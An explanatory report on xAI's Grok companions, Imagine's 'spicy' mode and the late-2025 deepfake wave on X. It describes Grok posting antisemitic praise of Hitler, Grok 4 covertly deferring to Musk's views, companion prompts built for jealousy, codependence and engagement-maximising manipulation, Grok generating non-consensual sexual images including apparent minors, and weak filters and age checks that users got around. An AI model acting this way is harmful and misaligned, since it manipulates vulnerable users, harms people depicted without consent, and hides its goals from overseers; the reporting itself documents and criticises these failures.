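# Grok Companions, Imagine's "Spicy" Mode and Grokipedia

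## What did xAI release in 2025, and how did the dispute begin?

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released Grok companions, Grok Imagine and Grokipedia between July and October 2025. Companions are animated characters in the app for Grok, the company's chatbot. Each talks by voice and has a lasting role. Ani, for example, is an anime girlfriend. Grok Imagine turns a written description or a photograph into a picture or short video, and came with a "spicy" setting for sexually suggestive or nude material. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes. Musk offered it as a replacement for Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased.

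Critics of these products feared manipulation, in which the company turns a user's affection for a character into hours of use and subscription fees. They also feared harm to minors, who might see sexual material in the products or be depicted in it. Because a single owner now had a chatbot, an encyclopedia and a social network, critics were also worried about epistemic influence, meaning power over what people believe or what answers they get from AI systems.

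### One owner

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, promising a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he thought politically correct. xAI released Grok that November, at first only to paying users of X, formerly Twitter, which Musk had bought the year before. In March 2025 xAI took over X, which carried much of Grok's output, in a share deal that valued X at $33 billion and xAI at $80 billion.

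People can use Grok through a mobile app, a website and the @grok account on X. *Grok and @grok on X*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, explains that, unlike an ordinary chatbot window, the account answers in public when a user tags it in a reply, and its answers can spread like any other post. Grok also searches X for material when it composes answers. Imagine tied Grok more closely to X by letting users make videos from images there, including other people's photographs. By August 2025, they could do this by holding a finger on any image in the app, according to iPhone in Canada's *Grok 4 Goes Free, Brings Its Viral Photo-to-Video Feature to All* (2025).

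Much of what Grok does depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions, written in ordinary prose, that a company gives a chatbot and that users normally never see. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reproduced one that leaked from Grok's website, which includes the lines "You have an ELEVATED and WILD voice. You are a crazy conspiracist." A few such sentences can change the answers that every user gets. In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in response.

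Musk had only limited control over Grok's opinions. A month before that episode, the chatbot had replied to one of his posts that no trustworthy source backed the genocide claim. In June he complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to correct it. In July, after xAI released a new model, Grok 4, users noticed that it often searched X for Musk's views before answering questions on contested subjects such as abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, had inferred that it should align itself with the company, and rewrote the prompt to require independent analysis. If xAI is right, nobody had ordered Grok to defer to Musk. That is in some ways more troubling than an order, because no one could have discovered the behavior by reading the prompt.

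SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Gerut (2026) called the deal unconventional in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), the business took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump began promoting "super intelligence" as the term for AI.

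### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The chatbot's system prompt had new instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. Four days later the @grok account praised Adolf Hitler. When asked about a woman in a screenshot, Grok wrongly identified her as Cindy Steinberg, the name on a troll account, and drew attention to the surname. In another post it accused Steinberg of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate". Elsewhere it called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. By that evening the account had stopped giving text replies. The same week, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok over insults to President Erdoğan. After repeated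 obscene posts about Poland's prime minister, a Polish minister also said that week that he would ask the European Union to investigate.

Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a fuller account. It said that an update to code that fed the @grok account, separate from the language model itself, had restored older instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to "tell it like it is", not to fear offending people, and to mirror the tone of the X users it was answering, so extremist posts drew extremist replies. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the instructions xAI blamed were missing from the set it had published on GitHub. The transparency measure introduced in May had therefore given outsiders no way to foresee the fault.

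xAI lost a planned partnership with the US government because of the episode, 404 Media reported, but on 14 July the Department of Defense announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The companions came out the same day, and reporters linked the launch to the episode. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Turns His AI Into a Flirty Anime Girlfriend* ran under the line "From Hitler apologist to anime waifu" ("waifu" is fan slang for a fictional character whom someone treats as a romantic partner). The timing explains why so few reporters gave xAI the benefit of the doubt on safety, though it is little evidence that the companions themselves were dangerous, since they ran on other instructions.

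### Three launches in fifteen weeks

| Product | Opened | Where | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions | 14 July 2025 | Grok app for iPhone | Announced for SuperGrok subscribers ($30 a month); in practice, any user who switched them on |
| Grok Imagine | 28 July for a waiting list; by 5 August for subscribers | Grok app for iPhone | SuperGrok or X Premium+ subscribers; everyone, for a limited time, by 11 August |
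| Grokipedia | 27 October 2025 | Its own website | Anyone, free |

Accounts conflict on who could use the companions. Musk's post, quoted in Soap Central's *What is Companion mode?*, told "@SuperGrok subscribers" to turn the feature on in settings, and outlets that worked from the announcement repeated this restriction. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* (2025) described a feature for paid subscribers, and The Decoder's *Grok introduces interactive AI avatars for iOS app* said a SuperGrok account was required. Reporters who opened the app found that free users had access too. The writer of The Verge's launch report, *Elon Musk’s AI bot adds a ridiculous anime companion with ‘NSFW’ mode*, could talk to both characters on a free account. NBC News' *Musk's Grok 'companions' include a flirty anime character and an anti-religion panda* found that users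 without a subscription could opt in. The first-hand tests deserve more weight. A paywall would at least have required a child to have a payment card to reach Ani, but there was no reliable paywall from the first day.

According to Willison, SuperGrok cost $30 a month or $300 a year, and a higher tier, SuperGrok Heavy, cost $300 a month. Confusion between the two $300 prices probably led to the claim, repeated by Soap Central, that Ani required a $300 monthly subscription.

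The dates given for Grok Imagine's release, from 28 July to 6 August, mark stages of one rollout, which began with a waiting list. Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025), dated 5 August, described a rollout to paying iPhone users, so the 6 August date that Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grok Imagine launches 'Spicy Mode' for AI‑generated adult videos* (2025) gives for the start of testing is at least a day late. Access came with SuperGrok or with Premium+, the top subscription on X. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* priced Premium+ at $35 a month. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* put it at $84 a year, but that figure fits X's cheaper Premium tier. About a week after the subscriber launch, xAI made Imagine free for a limited time, while reporters were still finding out what the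 spicy setting would produce.

Its output included sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of a real person, made without that person's consent. Videos of the singer Taylor Swift were the first to make the news. Campaigners and lawmakers often use the broader term "non-consensual intimate imagery", which also covers real pictures shared against the subject's will.

Grokipedia, by contrast, was free to read without an account and raised no age question. Musk announced it about a month before its first version went online on 27 October.

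### How the argument ran

On Monday 14 July, Musk announced the companions to his more than 200 million followers on X, calling the release a "soft launch" and promising to make the characters easier to switch on. Journalists tried them that day and the next, and published what they saw. On Tuesday the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American anti-pornography group, called on xAI to remove Ani. By Thursday Musk was advertising the next character, a man called Valentine. An xAI developer joked on X that "literally no one asked us to launch waifus, but we did so anyway". The Independent's *Musk’s AI company testing two ‘companions’* interpreted the remark as a sign that the idea had come from Musk and his developers.

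AI researchers responded on the same network. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in mid-July that the companion mode amplified the worst of chatbots' existing problems with emotional dependence. He also criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without the safety documentation that other laboratories publish. Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, which is a reason to check his claims, but anyone could verify that the documentation was missing.

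Musk kept promoting the characters. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, he shared a clip of Ani dancing in underwear and argued that companions would strengthen people's real-world connections. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that presses technology companies to make safer products, saw a "race to intimacy" in which companies cultivate attachment to gain engagement and market share. Neither offered data at that stage. Both claims could be true, since Carlton was describing companies' incentives and Musk the effect on users.

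xAI itself contributed very little. It did not respond when NBC News asked about the companions, nor when The New York Times asked what guardrails they had. By late 2025 journalists who wrote to the company's press address were receiving an automated reply of three words, "Legacy Media Lies".

When xAI did not comment, some reporters questioned its chatbots instead. Anna Desmarais asked Grok about Ani for *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend*, and it replied that the sexual version required age authentication and was closed to children. NBC News got Ani to condemn Grok's antisemitic posts. Such answers are weak evidence about the product or the company, because a chatbot can generate a plausible account of its safeguards even if it has no information about them. Musk made the same point in August 2025, after X briefly suspended the @grok account.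 When the chatbot attributed the suspension to its comments on Gaza, Musk said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended."

The journalists' tests also have limits. Most involved one person using one account for a few hours, and xAI changed the products as complaints came in, toning down the abusive red panda Bad Rudi after users objected. Such a test can prove that a product did something on a given day, but not how often the same thing happened to ordinary users.

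On 14 August a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state authorities to act against the spicy setting. Its letter, *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), cited laws on intimate imagery, deceptive trade practices and children's online privacy.

### What rival companies allowed

Romantic chatbots were an established business before Ani. Replika, an app launched in 2017, sold romantic relationships with its characters. Its maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and, after an outcry from users, restored it for existing customers the next month. Character.AI, whose users design their own characters, banned pornographic content but let teenagers hold open-ended conversations until it barred under-18s from them in November 2025. By then several families had sued it, including a parent whose son had killed himself. The Independent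 noted that users of both services mostly exchanged text with a still picture, whereas Grok's characters moved and spoke. Meta, the owner of Facebook, confirmed in August 2025 that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and said it had deleted those passages.

The large general-purpose developers were stricter about sexual images. Google and OpenAI barred explicit material from their video generators, Veo 3 and Sora, and Cyber Daily said the spicy setting set Imagine apart from them. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited all sexually explicit content. Other companies had sold artificial girlfriends before xAI, but xAI was unusual among leading AI developers in building one into its main chatbot and adding a video generator that could produce nudity three weeks later.

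OpenAI also considered allowing sexual content, but in a narrower form than Ani or the spicy setting. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the lack of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of the company giving up growth for the sake of its users. On 14 October he announced that from December ChatGPT would allow written erotica for adults who had verified their age, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". OpenAI did not release the feature in December. It moved the date to the first quarter of 2026, then put the feature on hold indefinitely in March 2026.

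## How do the companions build attachment, and could children reach them?

Ani is a blonde anime character in a short black dress and fishnet stockings, with a slow, sultry voice. The Conversation (2025) called Ani the most popular of Grok's companions and reported that Grok became the top app in Japan within two days of their launch. Bad Rudi (or Rudy) is a red panda that insults the user and proposes crimes. Its prompt describes it as the "BIGGEST TROLL IN THE UNIVERSE" and gives it the goal of causing chaos. A milder version, Good Rudi, tells children's stories. Valentine is the male romantic lead. Protect Young Eyes, which reviews apps for parents, describes him as a broody character in the style of Edward Cullen, the vampire in the *Twilight* novels. xAI later added Mika, an anime biker girl.

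### How Ani works

Most of what outsiders know about the companions' design concerns Ani. The GitHub user cyoungberg posted a configuration file that appears to come from the Grok app (*Grok Companion Extracted Params*). In this file, Ani runs on several prompts, each with a different purpose.

The system prompt describes Ani as a 22-year-old from a small town who grew up with a little dog named Dominus. It casts Ani as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a "commited, codepedent relationship" [sic]. Codependence ordinarily means an unhealthy attachment in which partners rely on each other too much. The prompt also makes Ani "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and has it expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Ani is supposed to talk like a girlfriend instead of an assistant, reveal its life story gradually, be sexually explicit and "initiate most of the time". The prompt discourages asking whether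 the user is comfortable with a subject, on the grounds that the question feels unnatural. People ask that question to find out whether they have gone too far, so discouraging it matters when the character is also instructed to initiate sex talk.

With a second prompt, a model reads the exchange and picks the avatar's animation. The avatar can spin, dance, come closer, undress, or show shyness, love or sadness, and the app can play a heartbeat. A third prompt is for scenery. If the user suggests a jazz bar, a model writes descriptions for a matching background picture and soft music.

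The affection score, which the file calls a romance meter, has its own prompts. A model grades each exchange and adds or subtracts points on a scale from 0 to 100. The total then changes how Ani sounds. At 5 points or fewer, Ani's instructions include answering in a slightly sad voice. From 6 to 35 points the voice is happy and curious, and above 75 it is "sexy" and open to sexual topics. A user who has been rude therefore hears a disappointed girlfriend. The grading rules change as the relationship advances:

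| User's message | First stage | "Interested" stage | "Intimate" stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Opening up about hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Sexual compliment | −5 to −10 if judged too early | −8 to −14 if judged too early | +5 to +10 |
| Rudeness | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |

Under these rules, a user earns the most points by courting Ani first and turning to sex later. Confiding in Ani earns fewer points than flirting at every stage. A user who started from zero and made only light romantic comments would reach the "interested" state, which begins at 35 points, after four to seven comments.

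Ani's clothing depends on another counter. The file sets a goal of 200 experience points for level 3, which unlocks a "Hot" button that users can press to request an outfit change. The *Complete Guide to Ani*, by the software vendor CyberLink, puts a sheer black outfit at level five and gives the affection score a range of −10 to +15, which matches nothing in the file. It is unclear how the 200 points relate to the 100-point meter, so the number of messages needed to unlock the "Hot" outfit is unknown. CyberLink also says that xAI temporarily disabled outfit changes because of concerns about Ani's provocative look.

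Sexual talk depends less on the score than many reports suggested, because the system prompt includes instructions for it from the start. The levels mainly give the user a reason to come back. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that by January 2026 the app also rewarded "streaks" of regular use with new clothes for the character and sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual scenes. One early user who had tried to talk to a companion about programming later received a notification meant to bring him back.

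Some users enjoy the companions. A reviewer on Apple's App Store who had tried other AI girlfriends praised Ani for having a body that moves and for looking things up between role-plays. Ani can be vague about what it is. When a columnist tested it for The Star's *We're all going to die soonish* (2025), it described itself as "real, I guess", or as real as anyone online.

### How the prompts became public

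Within days of the launch, the journalist Casey Newton quoted the "CRAZY IN LOVE" passage in his newsletter, Platformer, with the same spelling mistakes as cyoungberg's file.

A second copy of the text, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, offers better evidence that the file is real. The slot for the voice instruction is empty in cyoungberg's version. In this copy, it contains the sentence about a "happy, curious voice" that the scoring rules assign to scores between 6 and 35, and the Chinese translation beneath it has the sentence for the next higher range. A forger could have done this, but it is easier to believe that users captured the same working system at different scores.

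TipRanks' *Grok's Various Role-Play Personalities Have Been Exposed Publicly* says that the leak from Grok's website, which 404 Media reported in August 2025, included Ani's prompt, and that TechCrunch confirmed the exposure. Ani's personality is therefore well established. The point values in the table are less well supported because they come from one upload and xAI could have changed them at any time.

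The August leak also included a doctor, a "therapist" and the "crazy conspiracist". The conspiracist's prompt has it spend its time on the message board 4chan and watch videos from Infowars, a conspiracy outlet. It ends with an instruction to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* reported that a comedian persona was instructed to be unhinged and do whatever it took to surprise the user. The therapist is more worrying than the conspiracist because its label encourages people in distress to take its answers seriously, whereas an adult who selects a conspiracist presumably knows it is an act.

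### The argument over manipulation

Boaz Barak said that companion mode "tries to amplify" emotional dependence. This is a claim about design, and the prompt supports it, since someone at xAI wrote codependence and jealousy into the character. Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, called it "false" to say that xAI had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Such tests usually cover things like help with weapons, so his reply does not address Barak's point about dependence.

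Mike Solana, the editor of the technology publication Pirate Wires (2025), tried Ani and was horrified. He described it as a therapist who doubles as a webcam performer, and wondered whether Americans might become so entertained that they stop having children. In *AI Companion Piece*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accused him of applying the "moral panic playbook". Mowshowitz thought the sexual content was a minor problem and worried more about the rest of the experience. He argued that companies will by default use what a chatbot remembers about a person to maximise engagement, as social media companies did. He still expected society to muddle through, because the harms would grow gradually and people could correct them once they saw them.

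Much of their disagreement depends on whether a kinder product could survive in the market. Mowshowitz thought a company could build a companion that pushed users to make friends and go outside, and that many people would choose it. The investor Byrne Hobart replied that users would leave it for "the one who loves them just the way they are". Others thought the alarm was an exaggerated reaction to lonely men's sexuality, and that a companion might relieve some of these men's isolation.

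Mowshowitz was harsher about xAI in a follow-up, *AI Companion Conditions*, after learning of the notifications, which he called "truly vile". In the company's favour, he said that Grok's companions make it obvious what they are, unlike Meta's, which appeared in the same chat window as a user's human friends. He also said he had not yet heard of a Grok companion causing serious harm. That was weak evidence of safety, since the companions had been available for only about a month.

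Musk agreed with the critics that the technology is powerful. He wrote on X that AI is "obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system". In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to kill it with a single hit, and the limbic system is a set of brain structures involved in emotion. He also predicted that AI would raise the birth rate, adding "we're gonna program it that way". Futurism thought the two predictions contradicted each other. They would be compatible if companions gave shy people practice and then encouraged them to meet someone. But Ani's published prompt has no such instruction, and her character, a jealous girlfriend who expects undivided adoration, is poorly suited to that purpose.

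### What studies of companion use found

Mowshowitz relied on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, published the week Ani appeared. The survey found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romance, but only 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use. Among users, 80% put human friendships ahead of the companion, and 34% had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did.

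These numbers are evidence against Solana's picture of a generation lost to sexbots, but they are weak evidence about Ani because the interviews took place before it existed. Mowshowitz also noticed that Common Sense Media overstated one result. It said a third of users "prefer" companions for serious conversations, but the survey had asked whether they had ever made that choice.

Experiments come closer to testing Barak's fear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and for different kinds of conversation, over four weeks. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use instead of resulting from it. Voice seemed better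 than text for people who used the chatbot little, but that advantage faded with heavy use, which streaks and levels encourage.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. They found that the character responded to roughly 40% of them with guilt, neediness or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In controlled chats, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. This is the best available evidence that a clingy character holds people's attention, and Ani is prompted to be clingy.

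Experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which Mowshowitz summarised, give some reason to worry less about tailored persuasion. Adapting a chatbot's arguments to the individual increased their persuasive effect by less than one percentage point. But the experiments measured changes of opinion, and a person can become attached to a character without changing any opinion.

For users who are already unwell, the model behind a companion matters as much as its character. An April 2026 preprint, reported by 404 Media, tested how five models answered a person showing signs of delusion. Grok 4.1 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were the least safe, and the newest GPT model and Claude were the safest.

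None of these studies followed users of Grok's companions, and the evidence about those users is mostly interviews and reviews. The New York Times spoke to a woman named Vivian who credited Valentine with getting her to write poetry and wear makeup again. Another user, Diego Garrido, talked to Ani every day and sent feedback to xAI staff through a private group chat. He compared the hours to time he could have spent "with real people". Vivian's account supports Musk's claim that companions can help people. Garrido's shows a companion taking time away from human contact, as critics feared, though he seemed content with that.

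### Could children reach Ani?

When Ani launched, Apple's App Store rated Grok 12+ and listed its suggestive themes as "Infrequent/Mild". 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* compared that label with Newton's test, in which Ani described sex, including bondage. Apple's rules prohibit "overtly sexual or pornographic material". By January 2026 the rating was 13+, but Apple had meanwhile replaced its 12+ band with 13+, so the change does not necessarily reflect a stricter judgement of the app.

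Reports conflict on whether Kids Mode, a setting that parents can switch on, blocks the companions. A TIME report republished by Inbox.lv described at least one user who turned it on, disabled adult content and could still talk to Ani, although Bad Rudi became noticeably tamer. The developer known as Near Cyan set his age to 12 in the settings and reported that the companion was still fully sexual. Later, Rebecca Henrys of the British radio station LBC found that the child safety setting did block Ani. In *'I'm feeling spicy'*, Henrys also tested whether a child could get access by lying about their age. The app asked only for a year of birth. It blocked users whose answer made them too young, but the block did not carry over to another device.

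Henrys entered 1996 as the birth year, then repeatedly told Ani that the user was 12. Ani declined to have sex, citing the user's age, but kept flirting, and nothing in the app used the stated age to end the conversation. The reports most likely conflict because Kids Mode did not cover Ani at launch and xAI fixed this within weeks, without adding a real age check.

Common Sense Media ran the most thorough test. Between November 2025 and 22 January 2026, its testers used accounts representing ages 13 to 17 in the iPhone app, on the website and on X. They tested free and paid plans, with Kids Mode on and off, and gave both true and false ages in the app. They avoided sophisticated tricks for defeating safeguards, which most teenagers would not know.

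On the website, Grok never asked for an age, and anyone could use every adult companion. In the app, an account with a teenager's real birth date could reach only Good Rudi, but a false adult date unlocked everything. Grok did not treat users as minors when they mentioned homework, teachers or parents. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with explicit content. That failure is more serious than a child lying about a birthday, because it affected children whose parents had set up the app correctly.

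The testers also saw companions encourage attachment on these accounts by comparing themselves favourably with the user's real friends and acting possessively. One agreed at once to talk "all night". When a tester posing as a teenager described troubling feelings, companions offered their own company and did not suggest a parent or counsellor. Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and advised parents to keep teenagers off it. Its report documents failures that the testers were looking for, so it shows what a teenager could encounter in the app but not how many did.

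### xAI's answer and the regulators

xAI did not answer TIME or LBC when they asked about Ani. Its terms of service require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until 18, and its website states that Grok is not "appropriate for all ages". In a 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, xAI (2026) called the protection of children "a lodestar" and said it had sent over 135,000 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in 2025. Those reports concern suspected abuse, a separate matter from whether a 13-year-old can open an erotic chatbot.

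The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered xAI and six other companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to minors and how they make money from engagement. The order is not a finding against xAI, because the commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A month later, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called for strict age verification in *X Must Add Stringent Age Verification to Prevent Kids From Accessing Explicit AI Chatbot* (2025).

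California's companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI wherever a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also issue break reminders at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. The protections for minors depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, which is a weakness in Grok's case because the website Common Sense Media tested that month never asked for users' ages.

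xAI kept the companions through these inquiries. A 2026 guide by Protect Young Eyes, written after the Common Sense Media tests, still listed Ani, Mika, Valentine and both versions of Rudi, with an affection system that unlocked more intimate behaviour and an age check that consisted of typing in a birth date.

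## Why did "spicy" mode produce sexual deepfakes, and what followed?

Ani and the other companions are fictional characters, but Grok Imagine could make sexual videos of real people. A user either uploaded a photograph or typed a description and chose one of the pictures Grok generated. The user then turned the picture into a short video using one of four presets: "Custom", "Normal", "Fun" and "Spicy".

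### What the preset added

Jess Weatherbed tested the tool in the week of its release for The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). Weatherbed asked for a picture of Swift at a music festival, without mentioning nudity, and Grok offered more than 30 images. Weatherbed opened one of Swift in a skirt and halter top, chose "Spicy" and entered a birth year. The first video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong. Some later clips showed her only swaying or gesturing at her clothes, but in several others she removed most of them.

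When Weatherbed asked directly for nude pictures, of Swift or of anybody else, Grok returned blank squares. xAI's filter most likely checked only the typed description, which was innocent and so passed. The "spicy" preset added the nudity afterward, when the user tapped a button. A company can prevent this by checking the finished video, or by disabling the preset when the picture resembles a real person.

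xAI had already built something of this kind for children. Grok would generate photorealistic pictures of children and still let Weatherbed select "Spicy", but the videos then contained only generic movement. Some control at the animation step therefore took account of who was in the picture, and xAI had not extended it to recognisable adults.

xAI's acceptable use policy banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", which describes the Swift video exactly. The company also knew what the setting could do, since an employee, Mati Roy, had written on X that it "can do nudity", in a post later deleted. Understaffing may be part of the reason why the rule and the product were so far apart. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

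The age check was also weak. The Verge saw it once, and it required no proof of age. The Consumer Federation of America pointed out in its August letter that the phone app preselected 2000 as the year of birth. A child could therefore pass by accepting the default. The website had two buttons and highlighted the one for people aged 18 or over.

### The complaints of August 2025

RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, responded with *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. It cited the Take It Down Act, a federal law that RAINN had helped to pass that May. The act makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a verified request. RAINN wrote that Grok apparently "didn't get the memo". This criticism was premature because platforms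 had until May 2026 to set up the removal process. The act also did not cover videos that their makers kept to themselves, but sexual deepfakes can spread quickly. Hawkinson (2025), in *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*, noted that some posts of fake nudes of Swift drew 27 million views within 19 hours in early 2024.

The Consumer Federation's coalition argued that producing the images could itself be illegal. It counted 38 states with laws against AI-generated intimate imagery, and called the preselected birth year a manipulative design that might also be unlawful.

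The coalition also recorded one real safeguard in the app, which on 11 August did not offer "Spicy" for real photographs that users uploaded. The app still produced nude videos from generated pictures that could resemble real people. In its letter, the coalition called the limit "a small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any time, and warned that reversing it would unleash "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". xAI's most visible change that month was to make Imagine free for everyone, which gave more people access to the setting.

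### The undressing wave on X

The surge in sexual deepfakes came in late December, when users asked the @grok account on X to alter photographs that other people had posted, usually to put a woman in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok published the results as replies. Users needed neither the "Spicy" preset nor a video, but officials sometimes confused these image edits with "Spicy" mode. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, referred to "Spicy Mode" when he condemned the images in January, saying, "This is not spicy. This is illegal."

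X users had made such requests since at least May 2025. Fortune (2026) dated the escalation to late December, when Grok apparently began to grant many of them. On 31 December Musk advertised the trend to his followers by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

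The women in the photographs had rarely requested the edits themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, told Reuters that she had posted a picture of herself in a red dress with her cat. Grok made nearly naked versions of it, and after she protested, other users asked for more explicit ones.

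### How many images?

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that @grok had generated in the same week and used a Google model to estimate the apparent age of the person in each. It classified the person as 18 or younger in 2% of the images, or about 400. This figure includes 18-year-olds and counts young people in any clothing, though news reports often placed it beside the word "sexualised". Bouchaud checked these images by hand and found 30 of young or very young women and girls in minimal clothing. Some images in the sample showed children under five. The sample was not exhaustive, and software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

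In *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), Reuters counted 102 public requests for Grok to put people in bikinis during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern time, on 2 January. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more, so a little over a quarter are known to have succeeded at least partly. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, and a later count would have missed them.

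The hourly figure comes from Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes. Bloomberg published it first, and The Star carried the report as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, Oh found that Grok generated about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Five other leading sites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Oh's Grok count included merely suggestive images.

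Two larger estimates followed. Conger and colleagues had one AI model find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group that Musk sued in 2023, classified a random sample and extrapolated to three million sexualised images. The shares differ mainly because the definitions do:

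| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women only | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | Sexual poses, revealing clothes including swimwear, or suggestive fluids | 65% |
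| Oh | 5–6 January | One day's output | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |

Conger and colleagues conservatively put the total at 1.8 million images in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour. That is close to the figure Oh reached by a separate method, so the scale is not in serious doubt. However, none of the counts could establish whether the people pictured had consented, and some people asked for pictures of themselves.

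The estimate for children is much less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and calculated from them that Grok had produced more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle presents the estimate as a minimum, citing "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and also applies that legal term to a category that included children in swimwear.

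The most explicit material came from Grok's own app and website. WIRED reported on 7 January that AI Forensics had recovered about 800 images and videos made there, and that almost 10% appeared to show photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. The 800 were what the researchers could find rather than a random sample, so the percentage cannot be applied to everything Imagine produced, nor does it show whether the people were real. Even so, about 80 such items is a serious finding.

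### How Musk and X answered

Musk first responded with jokes, posting laughing emojis at bikini edits, including those of himself. On 3 January he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* gives this position some support. Its analysis of data from 7 January found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse, and it traced full or partial locations for 20 of the worst repeat offenders, whom X could have pursued.

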